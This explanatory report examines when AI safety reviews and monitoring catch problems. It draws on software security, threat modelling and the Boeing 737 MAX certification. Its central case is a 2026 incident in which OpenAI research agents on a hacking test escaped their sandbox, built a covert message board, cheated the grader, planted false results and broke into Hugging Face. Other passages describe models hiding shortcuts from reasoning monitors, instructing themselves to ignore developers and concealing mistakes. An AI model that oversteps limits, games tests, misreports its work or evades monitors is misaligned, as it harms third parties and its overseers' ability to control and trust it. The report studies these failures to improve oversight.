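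Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that not observing failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI advised readers to consider the card's test results together with its findings on evaluation awareness.

A model that misbehaved rarely enough could pass tests without recognising them. Anthropic checked whether Mythos Preview could act this rarely on purpose by instructing it to take a harmless action in 1% of 4,000 trials, or about 40 times. It never took the action without help and took it 18 times when given a suggested method for making random choices, so it seems bad at this strategy for now.

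### Abilities that appear after the tests

Testers can measure a model only with the methods and tools they have at the time, and tests improve after the model's release. Outside testers had tried Mythos Preview on networks that deliberately contained common weaknesses. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI designed to be secure, with no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra, which had been on the market for three months, still found a way into the network.

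The newer GPT-6.2 Astra also completed the attack in all 12 of its attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because no security team was watching and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. AISI had also turned off the cyber safeguards, so a customer could not simply repeat the attack with the public version. GPT-6 Astra may not have changed since September, but AISI had built a harder test, and the people who decided on the release did not have its result.

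Measured ability can also rise quickly for a single family of models. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos reportedly completed an attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and in about 6 of 10 in a later round. It also reportedly became the first leading model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system. It is unclear how much of the gain came from changes to the model and how much from the way AISI ran the tests. Either way, a company that approved a release based on the April figure would have relied on about half the later success rate.

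Companies often change a model after release, and they may not expect a small change to matter. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, but concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. That conclusion fits poorly with its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires a review of a small update only after someone discovers that it is unexpectedly capable. The framework covers severe risks rather than the flattery seen in the GPT-4o update, but a series of small changes could also increase a dangerous skill. One solution would be to run a short set of tests after every update, and a full review once the changes since the last full review are substantial in total, much as Meta does for added computing.

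Reviewers can also try to anticipate what other people will add to a model. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it, using reinforcement learning on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking exercises with programming tools. The resulting model was less capable in these areas than o3, an existing OpenAI model rated below the company's High capability level. This was much better evidence for a release decision than a test of the original model would have been. But the researchers had only the training methods and tools of 2025, and anyone who downloaded the weights can try again with newer ones.

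## Does continuous monitoring catch what one-off reviews miss?

After a one-off review ends, people give the model tasks that nobody tested. Continuous review can cover that later work, and it can also run during training and testing. It is useful only if it covers the right work and somebody is ready to stop that work at any hour.

OpenAI had some success with continuous monitoring in 2026, when a few staff tried a model trained for very long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during this internal use that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. It monitored sequences because a series of steps can be harmful even if each step looks innocent. Anthropic's earlier monitoring of Mythos Preview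 was similarly useful.

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, it found evidence that some of its other models had broken into Hugging Face.

### Signals and decisions before the Hugging Face break-in

The models were taking ExploitGym, an 898-task test of hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test and ran each AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. When its agents got stuck, they looked for ways to cheat. They exchanged messages through a shared internal service, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers.

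OpenAI's technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give the dates when the company had some sign of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Training continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
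| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that the shared service had an intruder with administrator control | It took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | It asked Hugging Face the next day whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual use of credentials | It investigated, began stopping ExploitGym runs and made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July |

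The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

### Why did the warnings not stop the tests?

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. They covered many of its frontier RL runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these capability tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated the model. An estimate of a model's abilities is a poor basis for deciding what to monitor during a capability test, because the company runs the test to find out what the model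 can do.

OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the incident is a favourable test because investigators had used what they learned from it to make the monitors better at recognising this behaviour. The agents were also remarkably open in their reasoning. One wrote of the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized," and carried on. The monitors might do much worse with a new kind of misbehaviour, or with a model that wrote less about its plans.

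Better monitors would not have fixed the second problem, because staff already had several warnings. On 27 June, the people who investigated the alert worked out that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route into the wider network. OpenAI does not explain why on-call staff let the run continue. Signs of hacking are easy to dismiss during a hacking test, so staff may have taken them for normal results. But the agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure instead of their assigned targets, which was a good reason to stop the run.

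By 5 July, at least two groups of employees had noticed the message board. The people leading the response that day apparently didn't know about it and did not grasp what the communication between agents meant. They treated the compromise as a security problem and handled it fairly well. Staff revoked credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board.

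But the repairs did not address the agents' reasons for getting out. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The research model had also been in training while the earlier board and internet access existed. By 8 July, a day after hacking tests resumed, agents were online again and had built a new board. Anyone who had seen the evidence from May, June and July together would have had a strong argument for keeping the tests off.

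In terms of the earlier formula, the risk was visible and people noticed it, but their findings did not change the decision. OpenAI partly accepts this. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the summary published the same day that they "should have".

OpenAI took some time to stop everything, even after it understood what had happened. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but six days later they found another checkpoint still running.

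### What could outside investigators check?

METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI models that may be misaligned, investigated the agents' behaviour separately. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

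The investigators describe the attack as an offshoot of a larger effort to cheat. Within four hours, the agents had a method that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, because they had read that the scoring software would check how they got their answers. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

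OpenAI's account also gives cheating as the main motive. In both accounts, the agents mostly tried to fool the scoring software and seldom tried to deceive people. This is mildly reassuring, though an agent that falsifies records to fool software can mislead a person who later reads them.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile on whether the agents actually falsified anything. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained false results that agents had deliberately planted, although all the examples the investigators saw were obvious tests of the method. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the logs accurately recorded false results, but a monitor reading those logs could still misunderstand what an agent had done. The investigators did not see agents successfully edit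 the original records.

OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the break-in, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs. Almost all the transcripts came from the week of 7 July, so the investigators could not study the warnings in May and June or the alert on 19 July. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, and they did not see its report before publication or confirm its claims.

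CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI brought in, helped validate key findings, but most of what the public knows about the missing monitors and ignored warnings comes from OpenAI. Much of it is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it more believable, though no outside party has published a check of it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, introduces a broader arrangement with outsiders. In this pilot, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company and assess its safeguards, its monitoring systems and its models' alignment. The rules include procedures for settling disputes and publishing results. If the assessors can see which work the monitors cover and how staff respond to alerts, they could examine both failures that the August investigation had to leave out.

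### How much does OpenAI now monitor, and how fast can it stop a model?

OpenAI monitors Astra whenever it uses tools. Since August, it has also required monitoring of all RL training and testing in which any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This rule would probably have covered the research model involved in the break-in. But staff still have to decide whether a new model is as capable as Sol, and they could again underestimate one. It would be safer to monitor every new model until tests show it is less capable. In the longer term, OpenAI aims to monitor all work in which a model has tools, which would make this judgement much less important.

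At OpenAI's estimated 20% overhead, a company that fully used its computers could do about 17% less of the monitored work (1 − 1/1.2), although OpenAI notes that the overhead varies greatly between tasks. To limit the overhead, OpenAI monitors in layers. Detectors that use little compute examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI reviewers, which study the agent's actions and reasoning and can alert people.

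Layers also reduce false alarms, but they miss more real cases. In an invented example, 100 of a million agent runs are dangerous. The first detector flags 95 of them, plus 0.1% of the harmless runs, which is about 1,000. If every flag went to staff, fewer than one in ten would be real, and people would soon learn to dismiss them. If a second reviewer cleared 99% of the false alarms and wrongly cleared 5% of the real ones, staff would get about 10 false alarms and 90 real ones, but about 10 dangerous runs would be missed instead of five.

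OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the company checks this system by testing the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and having people try to defeat the monitors. The audits are especially useful for finding unexpected behaviour, because recorded incidents include only problems someone has already found.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting the activity, which may be some time after the activity began. Anthropic's 30-day rule for reports also depends on when the period starts. Once OpenAI issues one of its most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

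Under the new rule, staff would have to make the case for continuing the tests, whereas on 27 June the tests continued because nobody had made a convincing case for stopping them. The wording still leaves some room for a similar mistake, because an employee who regards hacking as normal in a hacking test could dismiss a correct alert as false. The company therefore also needs to define which actions are out of bounds in each test.

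By November, OpenAI could stop a model much faster after deciding to. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects to every job in which a research model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system fails. A central record of jobs should help prevent another oversight like the one in July, when staff overlooked a running checkpoint for days.

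If everything took as long as the targets allow, a model could keep working for about an hour after the monitors first noticed a problem. That would have been fast enough to limit the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents needed almost 13 hours to get from one server to administrative access across several groups of servers. It would have been too slow to stop some individual steps. On 11 July, an agent obtained secret information from Hugging Face's servers three minutes after uploading a file, and agents were sharing stolen credentials 26 minutes later. To prevent that, the monitors would have had to react to the agent's preparations, which began more than an hour before the upload.

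On 18 November, OpenAI described how its safeguards differ by stage. During research, it relies mainly on containment. Before and during internal deployment, it tests alignment and closely monitors the model's behavior. For external deployment, it adds protection against customer misuse and large-scale misalignment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that training takes place without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online.

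The automatic stop is a clear improvement for one danger, disallowed internet access, which the team had noticed in late May. Under the new system, nobody would have needed to understand the significance of that access or persuade a colleague to act. The approach suits signals that are almost always bad and easy to detect. It would be much harder to automate a response to something like a misleading summary, which is sometimes an honest mistake.

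OpenAI also gave employees a clearer way to report such behaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams, and can appeal to senior leaders if overruled on whether to disclose it. The company promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, though complex cases can take longer.

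The first six reports covered several kinds of misbehaviour. An unreleased model from the Astra family wrote instructions to itself to ignore messages from its developers, and OpenAI found 27 summaries containing such instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes during training. Other models uploaded files to public websites without permission, in one case in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, so OpenAI may have discovered the October case only by searching old records. Such searches can show reviewers what the monitors missed, though too late to prevent the original harm.

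### When a model's reasoning stops being informative

Monitors that read a model's reasoning work well only if the model writes down what it is doing. Training can accidentally make that written reasoning less accurate. Google described such a case in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning.

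Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like progress to anyone reading its reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them, which a monitor relying on the reasoning alone would have missed, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The error matters for every company that trains its models to behave better after an incident. If developers punish a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn to stop mentioning it. In its account of its monitors, OpenAI discusses how to avoid giving agents a reason to hide what they are doing. Developers can partly protect against this by penalising only actions and results, not reasoning. They can also use several sources of evidence. OpenAI's detectors of internal activity do not depend on what the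 model writes, and network records show where an agent connected, regardless of what it wrote.

These sources can fail too. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when told to evade its monitors, so companies should not rely too heavily on any of them. A month without alerts is reassuring only if the monitors would have detected a problem. Companies therefore need to keep testing the monitors with simulated misbehaviour, especially after a change in training.

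### Bad behaviour that begins after the review

A safety gate before internal use relies on a model that passes continuing to behave much as it did in the tests. Redwood Research argues that misalignment can also arise during deployment and spread. This can happen without any change to the weights, because an agent can pick up a new goal from its notes, a document or other agents, and pass it on.

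The Hugging Face incident partly supports this argument. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a deadline of six minutes. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued. A reviewer who tested the first agent alone might have seen only its hesitation and concluded that it was safe.

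Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. So the same model could behave quite differently depending on what the agent had already read and done.

Rare behaviour is also more dangerous when it can spread. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 (an invented figure) would start a forbidden message board by itself. Reviewers who tested 100 agents separately would have about a 10% chance of seeing this. Among 1,200 agents at work, the chance that at least one would do it is about 70% (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰), and one is enough if the others join in. In July, one agent left the first message on the new board, and more than 50 others had posted within a few hours.

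On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material in the shared service that appeared to come from the earlier attack, and used it to regain administrator access. Withdrawing the first model would not have removed the material its agents had left in the service.

Reviewers can anticipate some of this by testing groups of agents and including misleading messages from other agents. OpenAI plans more training and testing of this kind. But reviewers can't try every combination of notes, messages and other agents that an agent might encounter over weeks of work. This is a strong reason to keep monitoring a model after it passes a good review, and to limit the places where agents can leave messages for one another.

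### What can companies learn after release?

After release, a company that runs a model on its own servers can look for patterns across many customers' requests. Anthropic gave an example in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, it detected suspicious use of its coding tool and traced it to a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations. It split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent, and told the model that the work was defensive testing.

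A test of the safeguards before release would have had difficulty catching these attacks, because testers usually judge whether a model should refuse a particular request, and the harmful purpose became clear only from many requests together. Monitoring limited the damage, but the attackers had already succeeded in a small number of cases before Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected.

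The company may also see only part of what happens. A customer can copy a model's answer into another program, or divide the work between several companies' models. Outside reports can fill some of these gaps. Users noticed the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days because it appeared in their own conversations. They are less likely to notice a hidden flaw in code, and a victim of an attack may not know that an AI model was involved.

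Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence in July 2026. OpenAI had found stolen credentials, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found traces of OpenAI's internal service. The companies saw the connection when they compared their records on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. A contact able to compare those records on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the attack, might have saved several days.

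A model's behavior inside OpenAI may also be a poor guide to how often customers will have the same trouble. The July agents ran without many of the protections in OpenAI's public products. In later experiments, the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is encouraging for customers who use those products, but the reduction depends on protections outside the model's weights.

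A developer that releases a model's weights openly loses most of these advantages, because it can't see requests, ban users or recall copies. In August 2024, the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page on Hugging Face, but other people kept copies available there. A developer that hears about a serious flaw can warn users and release a better version, but it can't make anyone switch.

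OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those in the July incident. If an open model is used in an attack, there may be no developer with logs to search, and detection will depend mostly on the organisations under attack.

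## What does software security research show about finding flaws early or late?

For decades, software developers have looked for security flaws before, during and after building their products, so researchers can count what each kind of review finds. The best-known argument for reviewing early is that flaws cost far more to fix when they are found later.

### Do late fixes cost more?

The claim that flaws cost more to fix the later they are found goes back to Barry Boehm, a software engineer who reported it in 1976 and expanded on it in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. He used data from large systems at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. On his curve for larger projects, the cost of a fix rose about 100-fold before the software reached the customer. The usual explanation is that later work builds on earlier work, so changing one sentence in a specification may mean rewriting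 hundreds of lines of code, along with the tests and the manual.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found that nearly every later citation for the claim that late fixes cost more led back to Boehm's book or related work. They also checked nine sources that a 2004 report on NASA projects listed as studies of the cost of late fixes. By their count, only Boehm's book used real project data, and four of the other sources were made-up examples.

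They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The teams had recorded when each mistake arose, when they removed it and how many minutes they spent fixing it. The table gives the median time per fix.

| Where the mistake arose | Fixed early | Fixed later |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 minutes, in requirements review | 24 minutes, in testing of single components |
| Requirements | 13 minutes, in requirements review | 33 minutes, in testing of combined components |
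| Design | 11 minutes, in design review | 17 minutes, in testing of combined components |
| Code | 10 minutes, in code review | 16 minutes, in testing with users |

Only the increase for planning mistakes was statistically significant. The times varied so much that some of the other increases may also be real, including the one from 13 to 33 minutes. But the largest increase is threefold, far less than 100-fold. The slowest fixes followed a similar pattern.

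The result is limited because all 171 teams used the same development process, which emphasises removing mistakes early, and two of the researchers worked for the institute that promotes it. Most of the projects were also small, with a median of six people and 61 days. The data end at delivery, and the researchers did not separate serious flaws from trivial ones. Boehm's claim may still hold for large systems or for flaws that reach customers. Engineers at Toshiba and IBM have reported that fixes after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones on large projects, but Menzies and colleagues could not get the underlying data.

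How much longer a late fix takes matters a great deal when a company decides how much to spend on early review. Suppose an early review catches half of all flaws, and an early fix takes 10 minutes. If a late fix takes 13 minutes, the review saves an average of 1.5 minutes per flaw, and almost any review would take more time than that. If a late fix takes 1,000 minutes, the review saves an average of more than eight hours per flaw.

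This calculation counts only the developers' time. A flaw that takes ten minutes to fix may have exposed patients' records for a year, and that harm can justify an early review even if the repair takes little work. An AI fault can also be fairly easy to repair and still do harm. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours, but people had already spent days talking to a model that encouraged impulsive actions. Boehm's pattern may well hold for faults that can be removed only by repeating a long training run. For most other faults, preventing harm is a better reason for early review than saving repair work.

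### Which methods find which flaws?

A company also has to decide whether to repeat one kind of test at several stages or use different kinds. Two studies of medical-records software are relevant, although both examined finished programs and so compared methods rather than stages.

*A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (Austin et al., 2013) compared four methods on three systems. In planned manual testing, a person tests the program against a list of attacks written in advance. In exploratory testing, the person improvises, based on experience and the program's behavior so far. Automated attack tools send malformed input to the running program. Static analysis tools scan the code without running it.

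In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical-records system with nearly four million lines of code. For the exploratory testing, 62 students in a security course each spent three hours attacking the system, and researchers checked the students' reports.

| Method | Flaws in the three earlier systems | Flaws in OpenMRS | More severe flaws in OpenMRS | OpenMRS flaws that no other method found |
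|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned manual testing | 136 | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 13 | 185 | 165 | 157 |
| Automated attacks | 732 (two systems only) | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Static analysis | 1,516 | 823 | 142 | 822 |

The two sets of totals differ partly because the researchers put in different amounts of effort. Eight people found 13 flaws through exploratory testing in one study, while 62 people found 185 in the other. For the automated attacks, counting rules probably matter even more. In OpenMRS, about 34 correct alerts pointed to each distinct flaw, and Elder and colleagues suspect that the earlier study counted every alert. That difference in counting may also explain why automated attacks found the most flaws per hour in the earlier study and the fewest in the later one. AI companies face the same problem when they count flagged transcripts, because a single fault in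 a model can produce thousands of flags.

The severity ratings also involved judgement. The static analysis tools had rated 233 of their findings as highly severe, but the researchers downgraded them, partly because an automated attack tool had given a similar weakness a low rating. The downgrade seems reasonable, but without it static analysis would have found 375 of the more severe flaws, more than exploratory testing did.

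The small overlap between the methods is a much firmer result. Elder and colleagues found 1,033 distinct flaws in OpenMRS, and only 30 of them were found by more than one method. Static analysis found about 80% of the total. If it had been equally likely to find any flaw, it would have found about 147 of the 185 that the students discovered, but it found at most one. Austin and colleagues also saw little overlap in the three systems they studied, where planned manual testing found the most design flaws and static analysis found the most coding mistakes.

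In the simple model at the start, two reviews were most likely to catch a risk between them when they had no overlap. The medical-records studies suggest that reviewers can come close to that by using different kinds of evidence. An AI company would probably gain more from inspecting its training environments, testing the model's behaviour and monitoring real work than from running the same behavioural test three times. Even two tools of the same kind can be worth using together. One of the two static analysis tools found 58 injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into a program's input, and the other found none.

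Using more methods also takes more work. For the OpenMRS study, four graduate students worked a combined eleven full-time months and twenty part-time months, in addition to the work done by the class. Elder (2024), in *Applying Software Security Assessments in Realistic Contexts*, concluded that extra techniques can improve results but that practitioners often consider a lower baseline sufficient. Some techniques are also too difficult for some teams to adopt. A thorough combination of reviews is therefore of limited use to a company that cannot repeat it for each release.

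### Threat modelling and the design stage

Threat modelling is a structured way to work out how a system could fail or be attacked, and what to do about it. Developers can do it before they write any code, so it is the closest software equivalent to reviewing an AI company's plans.

*The Battle for New York* describes how Stevens, Votipka and colleagues introduced threat modeling in 2017 at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. They taught 25 employees a method adapted from military planning. Each employee started with an objective and identified the asset it most depended on, such as a firewall or a working relationship with another agency. The employees then listed what that asset needed to function, what could make each of those things fail, and who or what could cause the failure. Finally, they wrote a plan to prevent it.

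The employees took an average of 37 minutes to do this and came up with 147 protective measures. They said about a third of these were new and another third would improve existing defences. Two senior leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats the employees had identified, though only 16 plans were detailed enough to put into practice immediately.

The city adopted many of the ideas. Staff installed 1,331 sensors on computers that nobody had been monitoring, and within 120 days the sensors had helped them identify and respond to 541 attempted intrusions. A new login check stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges. The city also invited outside researchers to attack one of its web services for 24 hours, and they found three previously unknown flaws.

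These results are useful but are weak evidence for reviewing a design before anyone builds it. The city's systems were already running, so the employees could draw on years of experience with them. The study also had no comparison group, and a different two-hour training, or just two hours set aside to think about security, might have produced many of the same ideas. Several of the measures, such as the extra login check, were already standard advice elsewhere.

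The exercise revealed gaps that the city's compliance rules had left open. Before the training, employees had mostly assessed risks during audits or when they approved new technology, and one said that "compliance is only as good as your last assessment." A month later, 20 of the 25 were using ideas from threat modelling in their daily work, and seven were using the method, which was meant for planning, to assess risks continually.

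AI companies could apply threat modelling to their research systems. OpenAI's agents used a shared internal service to exchange messages and reach the internet before they broke into Hugging Face. A threat-modelling team could have asked what would happen if someone took control of that service, without having to predict that an AI model looking for test answers would do it. The method is much less helpful for finding out what a new model can do, because the team would have to imagine the ability before asking about its effects.

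### How much do code reviewers miss?

In code review, a colleague reads each proposed change before it becomes part of the product. The code is already written, but customers are not yet using it, so the reviewer can send it back with little disruption.

Reviewers miss a lot even in a small program. In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a web application with seven known flaws, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a long list of findings may partly reflect a willingness to raise doubts. A company that punishes reviewers for false alarms could therefore lose some real warnings too.

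In another experiment, many developers who had missed a common type of flaw found it once the researchers warned them it was there. No comparison group looked again without a warning, so the second look alone may have helped. Still, a problem is easier to find when you know what to look for, which supports passing specific concerns from one AI safety review to the next.

Vulnerable changes are also rare among those that reviewers read. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) reports 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects, or about one in 650. The true rate may be higher, because the search for vulnerable changes could have missed some. A reviewer might read hundreds of harmless changes before seeing a vulnerable one, which makes it hard to stay alert.

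Researchers studying Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, collected 516 code reviews that caught a security flaw and 374 that missed one. These numbers do not give a miss rate, because the researchers assembled the two groups to compare them. Still, reviewers on a major project approved vulnerable code hundreds of times, so the project also needed later checks, however carefully people read each change.

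### Bug bounties after release

Many companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report security flaws in released products. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner studied the bounty programmes for the Chrome and Firefox web browsers over about three years. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties for Chrome, an average of roughly $1,160 each. Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 bounties for Firefox, an average of $3,000.

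SecurityWeek reported the study's conclusion that bug bounty programmes can be two to hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring expert researchers. The comparison depends on what work a salaried researcher would do. An employee can examine unreleased code and help fix it, whereas the bounty hunters in this study mostly examined browsers already in use. Bounties are good value as an additional review, but a company that relied on them alone would leave its customers exposed while it waited for reports.

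The number of reports or bounties is also a poor measure of how much harm a programme prevents. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), another study of Chromium and Firefox, argues that a report's value depends partly on the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw before the company's own experts could find and fix it. As an invented example, suppose one flaw could cause $1 million in damage, but an attacker has only a 1% chance of finding it first. Fixing it prevents an expected loss of $10,000. If another flaw could cause only $100,000 in damage but the chance is 30%, fixing it prevents an expected loss of $30,000, so the less severe flaw is more valuable to report.

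These chances have probably changed since the study. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in browsers and build working attacks on them, so an attacker with a similar model would need much less expertise. Defenders can use the same models to search their code before release. The older figures for flaws per hour are a poor guide to what a well-equipped team could find now. A company also has more reason to search early if attackers can search quickly after release.

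AI companies can also pay outsiders to look for ways around a model's safeguards. This works best for a model on the company's own servers. For a model with downloadable weights, publishing a report could help attackers more than users.

### What carries over to AI models?

Much of an AI system is ordinary software, including the sandboxes that contain a model, the permissions that control its access and the tools that record its actions. People can read the designs for these parts before building them, and companies can scan the code, review each change and hire people to attack it. Research on software security applies here with little adjustment.

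A trained model differs from ordinary software because nobody writes its abilities into the design. Its developers choose the data, the amount of computing and the rewards, then find out what the model has learned largely by testing it. A reviewer can notice from the design of a medical-records system that it never checks a user's password, but no line in a training plan shows that the model will be able to break into a browser.

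Static analysis can scan every line of a program, including parts that rarely run, but it has no close equivalent for AI models. Researchers can study a model's internal activity, as Anthropic did when it looked for signs that a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. But they cannot yet list everything a model might do by reading its weights, so they depend more on samples of its behaviour, which can easily miss rare faults.

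Fixing a model also differs from fixing software. Elder and colleagues counted two software flaws as separate only if developers could fix each one independently. In a model, a single round of training can affect many behaviours, and changes that each look beneficial can combine badly, as they did in the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users. After correcting a fault in a model, a company therefore has to test behaviours that seem unrelated to the correction. Programmers also retest software after a fix, but they can usually trace which parts of the program depend on the code they changed.

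A software flaw usually causes no harm until someone exploits it or a user triggers it by accident, but a model with tools can start causing harm by itself, even during a test. The browser companies could run a bounty programme on the assumption that some flaws would stay hidden until a friendly researcher reported them. An AI company can't assume this about a model that looks for ways around its restrictions whenever it gets stuck.

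One method from these studies would transfer well to AI. The researchers who hired 30 code reviewers knew about seven flaws in advance, so they could measure what each reviewer missed. AI researchers can train a known fault into a model, much as Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide an ability behind a password. A company could give several such models to its reviewers at different stages of development, without telling them which faults to expect, and record which ones they caught at each stage. It could also keep a log like the 171 software teams did, recording when each real fault arose, when somebody noticed it and how much work the fix took. With enough entries, the company could check whether its late fixes took more work than its early ones.

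## How has the timing of review worked out in aviation, medicine and university research?

Aircraft makers, drug companies and biologists dealt with safety reviews long before AI companies did, and some of their best-known failures resulted from badly timed reviews. Boeing made a flight-control system more powerful after assessing an earlier version. Drug trials often end before rare side effects appear. Biologists sometimes get a dangerous result that nobody expected when the project began.

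### How an approval went out of date at Boeing

In March 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner it had first approved in 1967. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a sensor gave a false reading, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down.

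Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, which sit further forward, changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. The software pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Originally, it could do this only at high speed, in conditions airline flights rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane also handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

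The table follows the account in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and finds the result "catastrophic" | Boeing never passes on this result |
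| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, to avoid "greater certification and training impact" | Early briefings present MCAS as a change to the older system |
| December 2015 | An engineer asks whether the failure of one sensor could mislead MCAS | The engineer is also authorised to do certification work for the FAA |
| 30 March 2016 | Managers approve the more powerful MCAS. About three hours later, the chief technical pilot asks to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | An official who does not know about the redesign agrees |
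| June 2016 | A test pilot finds MCAS working against him. Engineers decide that it needs no redesign to handle a faulty sensor | Boeing says FAA staff observed the expanded MCAS in certification test flights |
| November 2016 to January 2017 | Boeing submits its final safety analyses | The FAA, which had kept these approvals for itself, hands them to Boeing |

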